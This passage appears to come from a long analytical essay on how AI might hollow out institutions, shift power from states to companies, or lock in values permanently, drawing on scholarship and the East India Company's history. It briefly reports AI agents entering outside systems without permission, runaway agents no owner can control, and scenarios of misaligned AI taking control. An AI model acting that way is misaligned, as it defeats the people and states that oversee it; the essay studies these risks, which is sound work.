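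Some of this case rests on survey data. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. In another survey they cite, about "workslop", or AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it, 54% of recipients saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These are self-reports about individuals, and colleagues who send bad work without using AI presumably lose respect too. Hartzog and Silbey rely on theories of what institutions need to argue that such effects add up to the collapse of courts or universities. They write that putting AI into an institution immediately gives it a half-life, but every institution already has one, and they do not estimate how much AI would shorten it.

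It is also hard to separate AI's effects from institutions' earlier decline. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. They offer the US Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body set up in 2025, as a textbook example of AI's effects, because it used AI to monitor employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But the people running it had chosen to shrink the government and could have done much of the damage without AI.

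Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whose proposal Hartzog and Silbey discuss, think better design would solve the problem. They would let public agencies use AI only where particular people remain accountable and can check that the system works. They argue that AI could then make an agency more open. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards rarely survive in workplaces where people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. That seems true of many offices, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards cannot work, and it is a reason to enforce them.

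In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the paper warmly but says its criticism applies to current approaches to AI, not to every possible one. The paper's closing warning, which appears in a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is also more conditional than its title, predicting that institutions will dissolve if no rules limit the spread of AI.

### Whether people would let it happen

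Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out the people who would resist. In these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse. People who felt threatened by a technology have organised against it before, as the English textile workers known as Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as farm labourers did in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between those whose living depends on it and those it has displaced. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites.

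A prediction can also change what people do, as when rumours that a bank will fail cause a run that makes it fail. Jedlička thinks that warnings about AI could instead defeat themselves, by provoking a reaction strong enough to redirect AI before it reaches the feared level. He calls such a break from the expected course a social singularity. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. The EU, for instance, has a long tradition of protecting workers and might absorb the shock better.

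Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict, but he overstates the case in saying they consider only feedback that makes things worse. They discuss attempts to use the state to protect human workers and explain why they expect these to backfire. They also answer the point about different regions by arguing that countries that restrained AI would fall behind those that did not.

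Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while people's work is still needed. In 2023 Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking, which worked because the studios still needed writers. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would cost employers nothing. The machine-breakers faced a government with plenty of soldiers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. But early resistance may also be the hardest to organise, because most people still have jobs and the harm is only a forecast. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a government that crushed the unrest might end up stronger.

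### A model of neglect

Some months before Jedlička's critique, Sahoo (2026) tried to describe in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* how institutions might lose the ability to resist. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger risks. Sahoo expects AI-run media to make it worse by promoting whatever causes the most outrage. Governments would then hand more decisions to AI because it reacts faster than committees. Economists who can foresee a financial crisis would leave agencies where emergencies keep interrupting them, and eventually nobody left could challenge the AI's advice.

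The core of the model is an equation for C, the capacity of officials to question and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

Here D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, and U is 1 if they leave their own capacity unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. An agency that delegated everything would lose 17% of its capacity a year, and more than half within four years. With less extreme delegation, Sahoo finds that capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With other values of δ and α, this takes anywhere from 8 to 50 years, but it always happens, and Sahoo treats this as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

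The model always ends the same way because its equation has no term that could make capacity grow. Capacity shrinks every year in which officials delegate anything, whatever numbers one puts in. Real agencies can hire and train people. A model that allowed for this might still predict decline, but only if officials lost skills faster than agencies could rebuild them.

Sahoo's evidence for the numbers is also weak. Sahoo bases the rate at which experts lose skills partly on *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a paper about a different subject. As a historical test, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be closer to 5%. Any fall in this period also happened before AGI, so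 it could at most show that crises crowd out prevention.

The model does not fill the gap Jedlička describes either. In Sahoo's account, public outrage pushes officials to rely more on AI, whereas Jedlička thinks it might make them stop. Neither has evidence about which effect would be stronger.

### Telling hollowing out from ordinary decline

When budget cuts, corruption or bad leadership weaken an institution, its service usually gets visibly worse, people complain, and a better government can often repair the damage with money and staff. Hollowing out, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could happen while services improved and the economy grew. The clearest sign would be an institution that performed well by its usual measures while people's votes and objections had less and less effect on what it did.

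Sahoo suggests watching how often people challenge AI recommendations, but a fall in challenges is ambiguous. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and appeals drop from 8,000 to 2,000 after it brings in AI. The system may be making fewer mistakes, or claimants may have given up. The agency could find out by having experienced officials decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the AI's answer. If the error rate they found fell from 10% before the change to 2% after it, the agency's decisions would have improved. If it stayed at 10%, people would have stopped contesting errors. This test needs officials who can still judge a claim unaided, and being unable to find any would suggest that the agency had lost its ability to check the AI.

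For a parliament, the equivalent test is whether a change of majority changes the budget. Researchers could compare how much elections changed spending before and after AI became important. They would need a long record from before AI, because rich donors and bond markets were already constraining parliaments. They would also need to compare countries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, elections should lose their effect soonest where the share of tax that comes from wages has fallen most and where AI has replaced most officials and soldiers. If elections lost their effect equally everywhere, some other cause would be more likely.

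It would be strong evidence against their theory if people won large concessions from a government after most of them had lost their jobs to AI. Concessions won while employers still needed their labor would be much weaker evidence.

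## Whether states would adapt or give way to companies

A parliament can lose its influence over the budget while the state keeps collecting taxes and running prisons, but Samuel Hammond thinks the state itself could give way. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes a future in which slow-moving governments break up or retreat to a few core tasks, and companies take over much of policing, regulation and justice.

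### Why the line between state and company might move

Hammond borrows from Ronald Coase, an economist who asked why firms exist. A manager could hire a contractor for each job, but finding contractors, agreeing prices and checking the work all cost money. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of supervising an employee, the firm does the job itself. A firm's boundary therefore depends on which activities cost less to organise internally than to contract out.

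Hammond explains the boundary of the state in the same way. People living near a factory could in principle own rights to the air and bargain with its owner over smoke, but thousands of people could never finish that negotiation, so the government taxes the polluter. States took on more work as industrial life produced more problems of this kind. AI might reverse the process, since a software agent could bargain for each resident at almost no cost.

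Technology has changed the size of government before. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. They compared places that railways and the telegraph reached at different times. The bureaucracy had been small and had relied on personal trust, but they found that it grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. Hammond concludes that liberal democracy is "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium", and that AI will almost certainly change that equilibrium.

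But in that study cheaper monitoring enlarged the state, and AI should make monitoring much cheaper. Hammond accepts that bureaucracies might expand, but he expects companies to gain more because they adopt AI faster and constitutions restrict them less. If somebody built a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect American suspects from being forced to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly run the same software on a video of a job interview. US law forbids employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. People who feared AI-assisted crime might then choose to live and work in places that private organisations monitored closely, much as they already put up with searches at airports.

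Hammond gives taxis as an example of a change that has already happened. He says their share of the New York market fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. A public commission had governed the trade, and ride-hailing companies such as Uber replaced much of its work with ratings and software. But in 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers, and London's regulator has twice refused to renew Uber's licence. The companies do the daily work of matching, pricing and rating, while governments still decide whether they may operate. Coase's theory is good at explaining who does a job, but less useful for explaining who can overrule them.

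The rest of Hammond's scenario assumes that the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators that use AI judges. Tax revenue declines because income shifts from labour to capital and because AI accountants make everyone's affairs too complicated to audit. Later in the decade families leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones. By the 2040s many cities have turned themselves into company towns, with checkpoints at the city limits.

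Some of these steps are less certain than the story suggests. In the invented country described earlier, revenue rose as wages fell, because the state managed to tax companies. Hammond also gives a reason to doubt that company towns would last. He gave up his teenage anarchism when he realised that small competing jurisdictions would be easy to conquer. They would have to merge, harmonise their laws and defend themselves together until they had rebuilt something like a state. In his own scenario, strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. Private government might therefore give way to states again, though possibly only after a long time.

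### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also consider the opposite danger. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. The state has to be strong enough to keep order and provide services, but voters, unions, businesses and the press have to be strong enough to hold it back.

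The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power. The right balance also differs from one country to another, so a government can't simply copy institutions that work elsewhere. A new technology can also strengthen one side before the other has time to respond.

One possible outcome is what Bullock and colleagues call the despotic Leviathan, a state that AI has made too strong for society to restrain. Such a state could watch everybody and enforce every rule. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions and rarely get a ticket. A government that enforced its laws as strictly on people as it did on Tesla would be much harsher, even if the laws stayed the same.

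The other exit leads to the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. This could happen if individuals, companies and criminals benefited from AI well before officials did. Hammond's company towns are one version.

A theory that allows for failure in two opposite directions can accommodate almost any bad outcome, so its value depends on whether we can use it to predict which failure to expect. Bullock and colleagues argue that much depends on how quickly the state and society each get capable AI. AI companies complicate this comparison because they belong to society but also sell to the state. A government that bought a surveillance system would gain power over its citizens but become more dependent on the seller. Citizens could then face an overly powerful state that was unable to defy a company.

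Bullock and colleagues do not think either outcome is inevitable, and some of their examples suggest how a state might use AI to keep up. The US tax authority audits a high share of the poor people who claim the earned income tax credit, partly because its old software can only handle simple returns. More capable AI could read the complicated returns of the rich, giving the state a way to check the work of the accountants Hammond describes.

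### The case that states would adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments will have time to adapt. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four stages that people tend to conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps as examples of early adopters.

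A technology can develop very fast and still spread slowly. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has to work out who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI spreads slowly where errors endanger people, and note that a disruptive enough technology may require changes to firms, social norms and laws before it can spread at all. If so, the state is involved from the start, because companies need its permission to enter some of their most valuable markets.

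In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they therefore advise governments to prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in few hands. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. It would also increase company power, because the state would in effect be giving a few firms a protected monopoly.

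A 2026 reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if they are right that AI will spread slowly, this helps the state only if companies are slow to adopt it too. Many of the areas where caution delays AI are public, such as courts, policing and benefits. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax department used a model to find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, so the follow-up was late and patchy. If private firms adapt within five years and tax departments take twenty, slow diffusion could produce the gap that Hammond fears.

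Britain's response to industrialisation is an example of a state adapting successfully. Richard Arkwright built his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Parliament first legislated on the treatment of mill apprentices in 1802 but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and many owners ignored the law. The Factory Act of 1833 created a national inspectorate with four paid inspectors. In 1842 Robert Peel's government brought back income tax, at about 3% on incomes above £150 a year, and by 1918 the standard rate was 30%. From 1870 most government departments recruited clerks by open examination, where they had once relied heavily on patronage. The same year, the Post Office took over the private companies that had built Britain's telegraph network.

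The economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimate that British public spending rose from about 9% of GDP in 1870 to 13% in 1913 and 30% in 1937. Industry gave the state more income to tax and better ways to collect the tax. But most of the increase came after 1913, and the First World War was a major cause. Spending was also a larger share of the economy during the Napoleonic Wars than in 1870, so the state shrank relative to the economy during much of early industrialisation, though the kind of work it did was already changing.

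Adaptation was also slow. Britain's factory inspectors arrived about sixty years after Arkwright built his mill. The state survived the delay, although many mill children died in the meantime. During a similar delay with AI, companies might become much harder for the state to inspect.

States may respond to AI in different ways. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) compares AI with the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Serfdom grew stronger in eastern Europe, where lords used their power to hold wages down, but feudalism weakened in western Europe, where they did not. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to push countries apart similarly, especially if it develops quickly and stays in few hands. Britain has set up an AI Security Institute to test models and France has a public-sector incubator that experiments with AI directly,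 while many poorer countries are still trying to get their people online.

### Companies that have governed before

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Their East India Company became the most powerful of the company-states, as Phillips and Sharman (2020) call them in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. Investors owned these companies and expected a profit, but the companies could also wage war, make treaties, mint coins, collect taxes and try criminals.

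For its first century and a half, the English East India Company was mainly a trader that depended on the goodwill of Asian rulers. When it fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine. It gained power as the empire weakened. In 1757 its troops defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. According to Common Dreams, its army peaked at more than 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of Britain's own forces.

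English judges came to treat the East India Company as a sovereign when it acted like one. The NSW Bar Association's *Everything old is new again* describes a case in which an Indian ruler sued over territory the Company had taken as security for a loan. The court dismissed his claim because it concerned a treaty between two sovereigns, and said the Company's power in such dealings was "in fact that of a state".

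Ruling Bengal nearly bankrupted the East India Company. By 1772 it needed a government loan, and Parliament attached conditions to the money. In 1784 ministers set up a board to supervise the Company's government of India. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. From then on, the Company governed India on Britain's behalf and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes. A large part of its army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown. The Company petitioned against this, in a document drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials. Thousands of its European soldiers also protested, chiefly because they had not been offered a new enlistment bounty.

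The Dutch East India Company, chartered in 1602, came to a similar end in a different way. Phillips and Sharman write that in the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas. It lost ships and trade in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 and never recovered financially. A new Dutch government took over its management in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799, and the state took on its colonies and debts.

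Phillips and Sharman explain the rise of company-states partly by the weakness of early modern governments. Rulers could not afford to project power across oceans and were used to delegating sovereign powers to towns, guilds and adventurers. A company could raise capital that investors left in place for years, and could pay for its own protection. It was also often better than a king at controlling agents who were months away by sea. The French, Portuguese and Danish monarchies tried to copy the model and failed because they kept control of management and interfered with investors' money.

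The same account explains the companies' decline. Forts and trading posts could pay for themselves, but governing millions of people and fighting European rivals were expensive. Meanwhile, European states had learned to raise taxes and armies on a much larger scale, so they could now rule distant territory themselves. An Independent Institute review of Phillips and Sharman's book adds that new intellectual trends also contributed.

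This is close to Coase's reasoning. Rulers handed powers to companies when companies could do the work more cheaply, and took them back when the state's own costs fell. This pattern suggests that AI companies would gain powers wherever governments could not do a job themselves, and would hold those powers most securely if governments never learned to do it.

The end of the English East India Company is encouraging for states. The company had once commanded more soldiers than its home country, yet Parliament took away its powers by passing an Act. Its charter, directors and investors were in London, and its British officers accepted Parliament's authority. AI companies are exposed in the same way to the governments of the countries that host their headquarters and data centres.

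Bengal's experience is much less encouraging. The Mughal emperor gave a single function, tax collection, to a foreign company that could perform it. He and the nawab kept their titles for decades while the company governed in their place. Company-states displaced only weaker states abroad, where the companies' home governments had little interest in protecting anyone. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. For a country that ran its tax office on a foreign company's AI, Bengal would be a more relevant precedent than London.

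An essay in Lawfare argues that it is a mistake to call technology firms sovereigns, because the real struggle is between states. The history of Bengal partly supports this, since the East India Company took the territory and the British Crown ended up with it, but Bengal's own rulers lost their power either way.

### What each side holds now

AI companies have the most capable models and most of the people who know how to build them. They can see how customers use AI, while governments often have to ask them for that information. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in India in 2026, encourage them to disclose usage data. Nagar and Eaves warn that what governments know about the technology may be months or even years out of date. A company can also change its product for all its users in a day, without a vote or public consultation, and it can refuse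 to sell to a government.

Some writers see the beginnings of sovereignty in this. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country* quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who says that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. An essay in Noema calls social media firms hybrids of company and state, but adds that they have no territory, taxes or armies. The historian William Dalrymple also says that technology firms have no armies, according to Common Dreams, but he argues that they are moving closer to the American military. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned several technology executives as officers, though this brought them into the state's army and did not give their companies one.

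States have several ways to put pressure on AI companies:

- Courts can make them pay. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.
- Regulators can withdraw licences. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the service.
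- Governments are large customers, and can take their business elsewhere.
- Export controls can close markets. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- Data centres need land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin for several years.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how a government can use its position as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic turned to the courts, another branch of the state, for protection. The company had kept its conditions, which a government laboratory could hardly have done. But the government could drop a leading supplier because others sold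 similar models.

The 2026 midterm elections offer an example of company power. Common Dreams reports that political groups backed by donors from AI, cryptocurrency and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had together spent more than $180 million to influence voters. The figure does not separate out AI money, and spending does not always win elections. If the spending works, AI companies could gain considerable control over the rules that bind them. But it also suggests that legislators still have power, since donors would otherwise have little reason to spend so much on choosing them. For now, the companies seem to be competing for influence over the state, not replacing it.

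In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that the state's legal powers will fail for a different reason. He thinks autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. Law works by holding persons responsible and threatening them with sanctions, but an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Veitch points to agents that run on blockchains and manage their own money and computing power. He thinks authoritarian governments would be as helpless against them as democratic ones. He also quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the software company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

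Law has dealt for centuries with things that cannot understand it. A court can fine a dog's owner or seize a ship, so it does not need to punish the dog or the ship. The same approach works for an AI system that runs in a known company's data centre. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that have no identifiable owner and can move from one computer to another, since a court would have nobody to summon. The state would then have to control the machines themselves. That might still leave states weaker, but it would not give their powers to the companies, because the companies could not control a runaway agent either.

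### How to tell which is happening

How a government fares when it tries to change supplier is better evidence of whether it has given way to companies than how many public jobs they do. Governments have long hired private firms to run prisons and collect rubbish, and a state that bought all its software could still be in charge. If officials could drop a company and restore the service within a few months, the company would be a contractor. But if benefits stopped or the tax office could not function, and officials had to go back to a company they had tried to punish, that company would have some power over the state.

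Arbitration offers a similar test of Hammond's prediction. Today a business that wins an arbitration may still need a state court to make the loser pay, and the court can refuse in some circumstances. The prediction would be coming true if AI arbitrators could enforce their own rulings, for instance by freezing accounts or cutting off services, and courts could no longer reverse the result.

Researchers could judge whether states were adapting quickly enough by measuring the time between the start of a harmful practice and inspectors enforcing a rule against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if that delay stayed shorter than the time the practice took to spread, and lose support if private use of AI kept speeding up while tax departments and courts got no faster. Researchers would need to assess large states that are home to AI companies separately from small ones that rent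 AI from abroad. The evidence from company-states suggests that the small ones would be in trouble first.

None of these tests would matter much if a company gained control of armed force. In 1858 Parliament could rely on British officers to accept its decision. If an army's weapons depended on a company's software, and the company could switch them off or give them orders, a government might pass the same kind of law and be unable to enforce it.

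## The case that AI could make institutions last far longer than any in history

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman from the research organisation Forethought, argues that machines that reliably followed the instructions of an institution's founders could keep it pursuing the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The East India Company's officers could have refused to accept Parliament's decision in 1858, but later generations would not have that choice if the institution's army were made up of such machines.

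They make three claims, all on the assumption that AGI exists and can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person:

- people could store a detailed account of almost any set of values without losing any of it;
- they could build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue those values competently until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping;
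- if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

These claims are about what would be feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that few people may want to build an institution they could not later change.

### Why institutions have changed or ended

In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, the sun disc Aten. He put up monuments to it and called one "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually came back, and Egyptians pulled down many of his monuments.

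Rulers who wanted permanence have faced problems besides death. Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *Weak point in “most important century”* that each new generation brings different values, that governments can monitor only a little of what goes on, and that droughts and shortages upset their plans. He adds that elected governments usually want to improve things, so they are less interested in keeping things as they are. Even loyal successors have to interpret a founder's instructions, and their interpretations shift as circumstances change.

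Outsiders and rebels have ended many regimes. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

Finnveden and colleagues think this record is weak evidence about the future, because AI could remove most of these causes. They argue that a new phenomenon could extend lifespans that had always been short, just as Ord warned that one could cut short lifespans that had always been long.

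### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which an institution or its values are practically impossible to change. This includes cases where somebody could make the change but almost certainly never will. For example, an immortal dictator who could free the country but will never want to has locked in the dictatorship.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in when great uncertainty about its long-term future gives way to a much smaller range of likely outcomes. A country can lock in some features and leave others open. If it were certain to keep holding fair elections, but nobody could predict who would win them, it would have locked in its voting system but not its policies.

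### Storing the founders' aims

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that religions and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But people can't look up answers about cases the writers never considered, so Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind they could ask. It might be an emulation of a founder's brain, if that ever becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time asking the founders how to handle difficult cases.

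Keeping several copies of a computer file protects it against decay. Suppose each bit of a stored AI model has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, which is far worse than real hardware, and that once a year a machine resets every bit to the value that most copies show. With three copies, most will have the wrong value for a given bit about once in 3,400 years. With 31 copies, a model of ten trillion bits would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a single wrong bit after a million years. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage.

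This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world. A global war or a determined saboteur might still destroy them all.

### Getting AI systems to carry out the aims

Institutions drift partly because human officials have their own goals. AI systems would serve institutions more faithfully only if developers had solved alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers gave it. The argument depends on this more than on anything else. Nobody had solved alignment in 2023, and in 2026 AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, which suggests that it is still unsolved.

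Finnveden and colleagues think that solving an easier version of the alignment problem would be enough. The AI would need only about human ability, and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive systems and study them for years before trusting them. Their values would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a ban on weapons of mass destruction would still work if the AI judged a few borderline cases differently.

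But only an institution that is already dominant has these advantages. While governments or companies are still competing, each has reason to deploy AI before it has finished testing it, and the winner might have won by using a system that nobody understands. Finnveden and colleagues accept that developers may fail to solve alignment in time. If so, they expect misaligned AI to take control, and ordinary human politics would probably not continue then either.

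A loyal AI system would also have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its aims. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AI. To prevent this, the institution could keep an unaltered copy of the original system and start it afresh for each important decision. It could reset routine systems often and have them supervised by systems less exposed to whatever might have changed them. Systems with slightly different experience could also vote, which would cancel out random changes.

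Voting among copies of a model would help less if the same thing had misled them all. Copies share the model's flaws, and a single persuasive argument might win them all over, so their mistakes, unlike hardware faults, would not be independent. If copies disagreed after hearing the same facts in different orders, a cautious institution could choose a safe second-best option and keep its systems away from the argument that divided them in future. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they say they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they are less confident about this part of the argument than about storage or defence.

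### Surviving disasters and enemies

Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An institution that faced only that risk would have a half-life of about 700,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution run by AI to last longer, partly because human diseases would not affect machines. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

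To resist human enemies, the institution would need military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that outnumbered people and use them to watch everyone. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to 7% of 2022 world output, and AGI might also make the world much richer.

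The institution might not need to watch people so closely. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving to found a rival power in space.

### A constitution whose drafters never die

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and give it the means to do so. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that newer systems had stayed loyal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, and his summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that their views would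 be decisive.

Suppose a republic adopts a constitution in 2050 that forbids the police to enter a home without a warrant. An AI system spends a year interviewing the drafters, and the government stores the resulting model in fifty places. In 2250 the police want to search a household robot that has recorded everything in its owner's house for thirty years. The constitution doesn't mention robots. The court starts 100 fresh copies of the 2050 model, explains household robots to each in a slightly different way, and asks whether the search counts as entering a home. If 96 of the answers are yes, the police need a warrant. The court also has the original model test the AI systems that command the police, to make sure they will obey.

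This court would remove several of the usual causes of change. Its judges would never die or retire, so no president could shift the meaning of the constitution by filling vacancies. They would understand the word "home" as the drafters did, and the police could not ignore the ruling. The constitution would keep functioning as its drafters understood it, rather than surviving only in name.

But if the copies split 52 to 48, the drafters probably had no settled view that covered the case. The court could still follow the majority, but the result might depend on how the court had described the robots.

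Drafters also disagree with one another and change their minds. In 1791 Madison argued, against Hamilton, that Congress had no power to charter a national bank. In 1816, as president, he signed a bill to charter one, partly because the country had long accepted the first bank. A model of Madison made in 1791 would presumably have kept ruling against a bank. Somebody has to decide which drafters to model, at what point in their lives, and whose view wins when they disagree.

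Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which AI can move value judgements to a different stage of the process but cannot remove them. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions in two recent US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. The answers depended heavily on how the prompt was worded, and both models changed their answers every time the researchers gave them standard counterarguments. This was a small demonstration with models that are now old, and newer ones may be less easily swayed, but somebody would still have to choose a method of interpretation and word the question.

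Some questions about meaning may have no right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of an ambulance in a park that bans vehicles. A judge who asks a language model whether the ambulance is a vehicle assumes that there is one correct answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that some gave the same judgement in almost every scenario. Even GPT-4's answers could change with the wording of the prompt, and they matched people's judgements only to a limited extent.

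The nearest thing to a preserved viewpoint today is a language model trained only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum, 2026) describes one called Talkie, whose developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. None of the models was fully persuasive, though they are improving. Those trained only on historical text were the best at recognising suitable answers, but were much worse than commercial models at writing their own. Drafters in 2050 could leave a much fuller record than anyone did in 1930, so these results are more relevant to a simulated Madison than to the court in the example.

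*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a more modest role for AI. A model trained on past cases would check whether a judge's ruling was a plausible extension of precedent. Human judges would still decide cases, and the standard could change as new rulings accumulated.

### Rivals, surprises and bad instructions

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that immortality would be enough for lock-in. Cities and firms can live indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also "rot" even when its code stays the same. A program from 1995 may not run on a new computer. An institution that kept its original AI systems could likewise find that they worked less well as the world changed. It could retrain and retest them, at some risk that their values would drift, or it could try to stop the world from changing.

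Stopping change is safe only for an institution without rivals, because a country that stopped developing its technology would fall behind the others. Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he suggests three ways it might still end. The first developer of very advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead. The major powers might agree to divide territory and leave one another alone. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone.

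MacAskill adds that two countries could make a treaty binding by building armies of AI systems loyal to it. Each side would have to prove to the other that its systems were loyal, which is harder than making them loyal. Continued competition might not leave the future open to change either. Karnofsky thinks it could favour beings who do little except work and gather resources, regardless of what anyone wanted.

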